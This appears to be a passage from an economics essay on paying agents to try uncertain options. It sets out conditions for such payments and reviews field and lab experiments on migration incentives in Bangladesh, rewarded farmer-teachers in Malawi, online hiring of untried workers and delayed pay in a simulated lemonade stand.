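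The principal also loses when agents' costs are private. With two agents and a trial worth 1, a principal who knew both costs would pay the lower one and keep 0.667 on average, compared with at most 0.417 when the costs are unknown. The agents receive 0.167 of the 0.25 difference as information rent, and the other 0.083 is surplus lost because the reserve price prevents some trials. With ten agents, the difference falls to 0.09. When the principal also has to learn what trials are worth, exactly truthful payments can slow that learning, with regret of about T^(2/3) instead of √T.

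### Conditions for paying

The following conditions favour payments tailored to the agents over the alternatives:

1. Unpaid agents would neglect the option because they have similar tastes and each makes few choices.
2. Enough agents will use the result. With a compensating payment, N must be greater than (1 + 1/α)·Δ/G.
3. Recommendations can't get the option tried, or they would take so long that the lost reward exceeds the payment.
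4. The principal can see which option the agent tried, or can pay for evidence that is hard to fake.
5. The results from paid agents apply to later ones, and payment doesn't distort what agents report.
6. Money can make up for a bad outcome, and the law and ethical rules allow the payment.
7. If costs are private, either several agents compete for the trial or the principal knows enough about costs to set a good price. With a single agent and a very valuable trial, flat pay is enough.
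8. The principal can pay early and then stop, either because the results settle the question or because it can keep them private and switch to recommendations.

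## Experiments in which people were paid to try something uncertain

The case for paying agents to explore rests on three premises: a modest payment gets people to try something, what they learn lasts and reaches others, and the gain exceeds the cost. Researchers have tested these premises with poor households in Bangladesh, farmers in Malawi, workers on an online job market and people running a simulated lemonade stand. None of the four experiments tested a VCG mechanism, because none used competing cost reports to decide who ran a trial and how much it paid.

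### A bus fare for the first trip

In north-western Bangladesh, farm work runs out every year between planting and harvest, just as the price of rice rises. Nearby towns have work on building sites or pulling rickshaws, yet many hungry families send nobody there. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak tested whether a small payment would get them to try sending someone, in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (2014).

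The experiment covered 19 households in each of 100 villages. Every household had little land and a member who had missed meals in the previous lean season. In 2008, households in 37 randomly chosen villages could get 600 taka, about $8.50, if a member left to look for work. This was slightly more than the cost of a return journey. Households in 31 other villages could borrow the same sum interest-free, and in both groups a migrant who reported in at the destination could get another $3. Another 16 villages received only information about jobs and wages in four towns, and the last 16 received nothing.

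Information alone had no effect, since 36% of households sent a migrant with or without it. The cash raised the share to 59% and the loan to 57%. Bryan and colleagues made these offers only in 2008, but also asked about migration in later seasons. The table combines the cash and loan villages.

| Lean season | Villages with the 2008 offer | Villages without it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
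| 2008 | 58% | 36% | 22 |
| 2009 | 47% | 38% | 9 |
| 2011 (a milder lean season) | 39% | 32% | 7 |

A modest payment led about one household in five to try migrating. It also went to households that would have migrated anyway. If every household with a migrant collected the $8.50, the offer cost about $22 for each additional household that sent one.

Bryan and colleagues attribute these households' need for payment to risk. A family on the edge of hunger that pays for the bus and finds no work may not be able to eat. The externality described at the start can't explain the need, because a family that learns how to find work in town gets the benefit itself every year. When the researchers subtracted the payment from what families consumed, many more households in the villages with offers fell to 100–300 taka per person a month, which is at or below subsistence. The loan worked almost as well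 as cash because the lenders were not expected to pursue a family whose trip had failed. In the end, 80% of borrowers repaid.

In 2011 they tried loans on different terms. A loan that required the household to send a migrant raised migration by about 16 percentage points. A loan that the household didn't have to repay if heavy rain fell in Bogra, a popular destination where rain cuts the demand for labourers and rickshaws, had about the same effect. A loan with no conditions raised migration by about 10 points, which could be due to chance. The rain-insured loan raised migration by 30 points among households that the 2008 experiment had steered towards Bogra and by 8 points among others, though the gap is not quite statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if people see migration as a gamble and want insurance for the place they would go.

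Risk doesn't explain everything. When Bryan and colleagues fitted their model to the data and let the simulated households save, most soon saved enough to try migrating without help. The model matched what people actually did only if households were implausibly afraid of risk. It is hard to say where else paying a bus fare would work without knowing what held these families back.

The charity Evidence Action later expanded the idea into a large loan programme called No Lean Season. An evaluation of the 2017 round found that the offers had not raised migration, and the charity closed the programme in 2019. An offer that doesn't raise migration pays only people who would have gone anyway, even if a first trip might be very profitable for the rest.

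### Whether the knowledge spreads

In Bangladesh the effect lasted but stayed within the household. Nearly all of the 2009 difference in migration came from households that had sent a migrant in 2008 because of the offer. A household's own trip in 2008 raised its chance of sending a migrant the next year by 40 to 50 percentage points, while trips by its friends and relatives had no measurable effect.

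The likely reason is that migrants gained an employer's trust, which they couldn't pass on to neighbours as they could a fact about the town. A typical employer owns a rickshaw garage and has to trust a stranger with a valuable vehicle. Among the 2011 migrants who had received the 2008 offer, 60% went back to the same employer. The break-even rule can still justify the payment, but the result is useful to the same household in later seasons, not to the rest of the village.

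Farming methods should spread more easily, because farmers can copy their neighbours. In *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2019) tested whether small rewards would get farmers in Malawi to try new methods and teach them to others. The trial covered 168 villages in eight districts. It promoted pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water) in four districts and a type of composting in the other four. Almost nobody used either method at the start.

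In 48 villages the researchers did nothing. In each of the others, one of three kinds of teacher was responsible for spreading the method: the government's farm adviser, a "lead farmer" who was better off and better educated than most, or five "peer farmers" whom the village considered average. Half of the teachers could also earn a reward, which depended on test scores in the village rising by 20 percentage points in the first year and on use of the method rising by 20 points in the second. The adviser could win a bicycle, the lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser and each peer farmer a package of legume seeds. The rewards were worth at most about $80 per village, whoever did the teaching.

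The table gives the two-year results from an earlier version of the study, BenYishay and Mobarak's *Social Learning and Communication* (2014). Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of other farmers using the method, compared with the 48 villages left alone.

| Who taught the method | Pit planting, no reward | Pit planting, reward | Composting, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government adviser | 2.2 | 5.5 | 19.0 |
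| Lead farmer | about 0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Five peer farmers | 1.7 | 10.2 | 26.1 |

Without rewards, composting was no more common than in the villages left alone. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised studies, reports larger gains for the rewarded peer farmers in its summary of the trial, *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*. It puts the gains at 14 points for pit planting and 39 for composting, and the rewarded peer farmers did best in both accounts.

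The peer farmers' behaviour closely fits the theory of under-exploration. Without a reward, they had no stake in whether their neighbours learned the method, and they scored hardly better on a test of it than untrained farmers whom other villages had chosen in the same way. So they had little to pass on. Peer farmers who were promised a bag of seeds scored roughly twice as high as the untrained group. The promise also more than doubled the share who held a demonstration or training session, and made them more likely to use the method on their own land.

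Peer farmers' own use of the method seems to have mattered most. Where they adopted it, other farmers tended to follow, even after allowing for the time the peer farmers spent teaching. The same wasn't reliably true of lead farmers. Peer farmers were also most persuasive when their farms were no bigger than their neighbours'. A neighbour with a tiny plot can't learn much from what works on a large one, so the choice of whom to pay affects how many others can use the result.

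Paying people according to how many others they convince gives them a reason to oversell. BenYishay and Mobarak checked for this by asking farmers to rate their teachers. Farmers rated the rewarded peer farmers as more honest and more knowledgeable than the unrewarded ones, so payment at this level did not reduce their credibility. Inspectors also visited farms to look for pits and compost heaps, which made it hard to earn the reward by making up converts.

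In one result that doesn't fit the others, farmers taught by government advisers knew more about the methods after the first year where the adviser had no reward than where the adviser did. BenYishay and Mobarak call this surprising, and the difference did not carry over to use of the methods a year later. J-PAL's summary lists only 25 villages with adviser-led teaching, so the comparison rests on about a dozen villages on each side.

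*Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture* argues that farmers who expect little profit from a practice are less receptive to advice about it and less likely to seek any. Paying these farmers to adopt the practice could therefore also make the advice more effective.

### Hiring untried workers

A public rating can spread the result of a trial without anyone having to teach it to others. In online job markets, an employer who hires someone with no record risks getting bad work. If the work is good, the worker can use the rating to win other jobs, but the first employer gets nothing extra for having discovered a good worker. Workers could in principle compensate the employer by paying for the job or working for very little. If they can't, employers will hire too few newcomers.

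Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and giving some a detailed public evaluation and others only a coarse one. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Practice on the job can't explain the second effect, since both groups had done a job, so later employers were evidently using the information in the evaluations.

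Pallais's experiment strongly supports the premise that the result of a trial can reach others. It is weaker evidence about payments to agents, because Pallais did the hiring herself, as a principal with direct control would, instead of paying other employers to do it.

### What the trials were worth

In Bangladesh, families that sent a migrant because of the offer consumed about 355 taka more per person each month. For a family of four over an assumed two months, that is 2,840 taka, or about $40. The family spent about 1,040 taka on travel, and the principal spent about $22 for each additional migrant household. The gain therefore exceeds the payments in a single season. This comparison leaves out later trips and the cost of running the programme.

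Consumption per person is hard to measure when one family member migrates, because a family that misreports when the migrant came home can appear to consume more per person than it did. Bryan and colleagues therefore also measured consumption in a separate survey at the end of 2009, and found it was still about 28% higher among families that had migrated because of the offer. Part of that gain may come from how families used their 2008 earnings rather than from migrating again.

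BenYishay and Mobarak estimate that the benefits of rewarding peer farmers to teach pit planting were 4.5 times the cost. The cost was about $17 per household, including all their spending on surveys. The benefit was $77 per household, the value of an extra 298 kg of maize in the first year. They found no clear gain in yields from composting.

The benefit looks too high. The 298 kg is a gain per hectare, so the calculation assumes that every household planted a full hectare of maize. The gain is also an average over all households in the village, although the rewards got only about one in ten to adopt the method. Adopters' yields would have had to nearly triple to raise the average by this much (18%). Earlier studies of pit planting in southern Africa found gains of 50% to 100%. If adopters gained that much, the ratio of benefits to costs would be between about 1.2 and 2.4. When BenYishay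 and Mobarak allowed for differences in yields before the trial, their estimate fell to 179 kg, which implies a ratio of 2.7.

Even the lowest of these figures is above 1, and it includes only one harvest. Farmers who keep using the method would add to the gain in later years at little extra cost to the principal. Farmers used more herbicide with pit planting but spent fewer hours on their fields, and BenYishay and Mobarak treat these changes as roughly cancelling out.

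Pallais's estimate covers the whole marketplace, which is the right scale because a worker who wins more jobs after a good rating may be taking them from other workers. Under assumptions Pallais calls plausible, the benefits to the market still exceeded the cost of the experiment. This suggests that some of the newcomers had been unemployed only because nobody had an incentive to try them.

### Pay that forgives an early failure

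A principal can easily check whether someone took a bus journey, dug a planting pit or finished a job. But when the principal sees only results, Manso's model favours pay that tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory, where 379 people each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods.

Participants took over the stand from a previous manager, whose choices they could see. They could keep the location and adjust details such as the product, or take the uncertain option of moving to a different location and radically changing the product mix. After each period they saw their profits.

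One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half of the profits from only the last ten. Suppose that trying a new location lowers profits by 20 in an early period. A participant who receives a share of every period's profits loses 10. A participant in the third group loses nothing, and earns more throughout the last ten periods if the new location is better. Participants on a fixed wage also lose nothing by experimenting, but they gain nothing by finding a better location.

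Participants paid only for late profits explored more than the other two groups and were more likely to find a better strategy. Consistent with the model, Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of early dismissal reduced exploration and that a golden parachute offset some of that effect.

The delayed contract need not cost the principal more. If profits were the same in every period, it would pay out half as much as the same share of profits from all 20 periods. But nobody else could use what a participant discovered during their 20 periods, so the experiment tested only whether the timing of pay can induce people to try uncertain options. The losses from a bad location were also imaginary, and small compared with those of a family in Bangladesh without food.

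The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the plans of their trials, lists a replication by other researchers as under way. The replication uses the same lemonade stand and compares the same three kinds of pay.
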